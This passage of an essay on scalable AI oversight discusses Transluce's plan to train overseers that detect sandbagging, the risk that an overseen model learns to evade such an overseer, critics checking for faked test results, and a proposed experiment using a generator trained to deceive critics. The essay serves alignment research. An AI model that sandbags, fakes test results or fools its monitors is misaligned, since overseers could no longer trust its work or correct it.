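Training on many such records teaches the overseer to predict what kind of task was involved when the rating fell by more than 1.5 points. The prediction suggests where to look for sandbagging. A person can then run the program on that kind of task and see whether the rating falls.

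Transluce plans to collect about 100,000 such programs, many based on experiments in published papers, and run each on about 10,000 inputs, which would give about a billion records. It argues that because the results come from running the programs, the training data can never be wrong.

The record correctly states what the program returned, but the program may not measure what people want to know. In the sandbagging example, the result depends on another model's ratings. If the overseen model hides its poor effort well enough to fool that model, the program will record no sandbagging. The method also requires someone to turn a question into a program, which is easier for sandbagging than for the question of whether a research plan is wise.

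The proposal has no results yet. It starts with small tests, on about 10,000 records and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and scales up only if those succeed. A commenter on *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* welcomed Transluce's wider agenda but asked how to train overseers once tasks are no longer easy to verify, for example when a shortcut can fool expert programmers. The commenter also asked how well an overseer would hold up under optimization. If developers used its verdicts as a reward, the overseen model could learn to evade it. Using it only for audits would reduce that danger, but then it couldn't correct the model during training.

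Such an overseer would complement a critic. A critic that reads two patches has no information about the habits of the model that wrote them. If experiments had shown that this model tends to fake test results on impossible tasks, the critic would have reason to rerun the tests.

### An experiment that would separate these views

A useful experiment would need tasks whose answers the researchers know but keep from everyone else involved. The marked errors in law and medicine from *FindTheFlaws* are a start, though the tasks would have to be harder, since current models already match or beat the human experts on most of them. The experiment could work as follows:

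1. Train one critic only on mathematics and code with automatic checks, and another on human ratings in the target field. Leave a third untrained. All three start from the same model.
2. Have each critic compare several candidates and advise people who couldn't judge the work alone.
3. Take the candidates from two generators, an ordinary one and one trained to write wrong answers that the critics approve, including long arguments with a hidden flaw.
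4. Include sets in which every candidate is wrong.
5. Record whether people choose a correct candidate, whether they can name the error that the experts marked, and whether they reject the sets with no correct candidate.

If the critic trained on checkable tasks beats the untrained one with both the ordinary and the deceptive generator, its skill carries over. If it wins only with the ordinary generator, the skill carries over to unintended mistakes but not to outputs made to look right. If people choose correctly but name the wrong errors, the critic is probably relying on cues that may fail on harder tasks. Adding an overseer trained on experiments about the two generators would test Transluce's idea, since that overseer should be able to tell which generator is deceptive.

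The experiment would also have to be large enough to meet Irving's objection. If 2% of questions allow an argument that defeats the critic, a test with 30 questions has a 55% chance of including none of them. It takes about 150 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and many more to measure how often the critic fails. A bad result with today's models, on flaws that experts can still find, would be strong evidence for the doubters, but a good result wouldn't settle the disagreement with Yudkowsky, because his claim is about systems far more capable than the people checking them.
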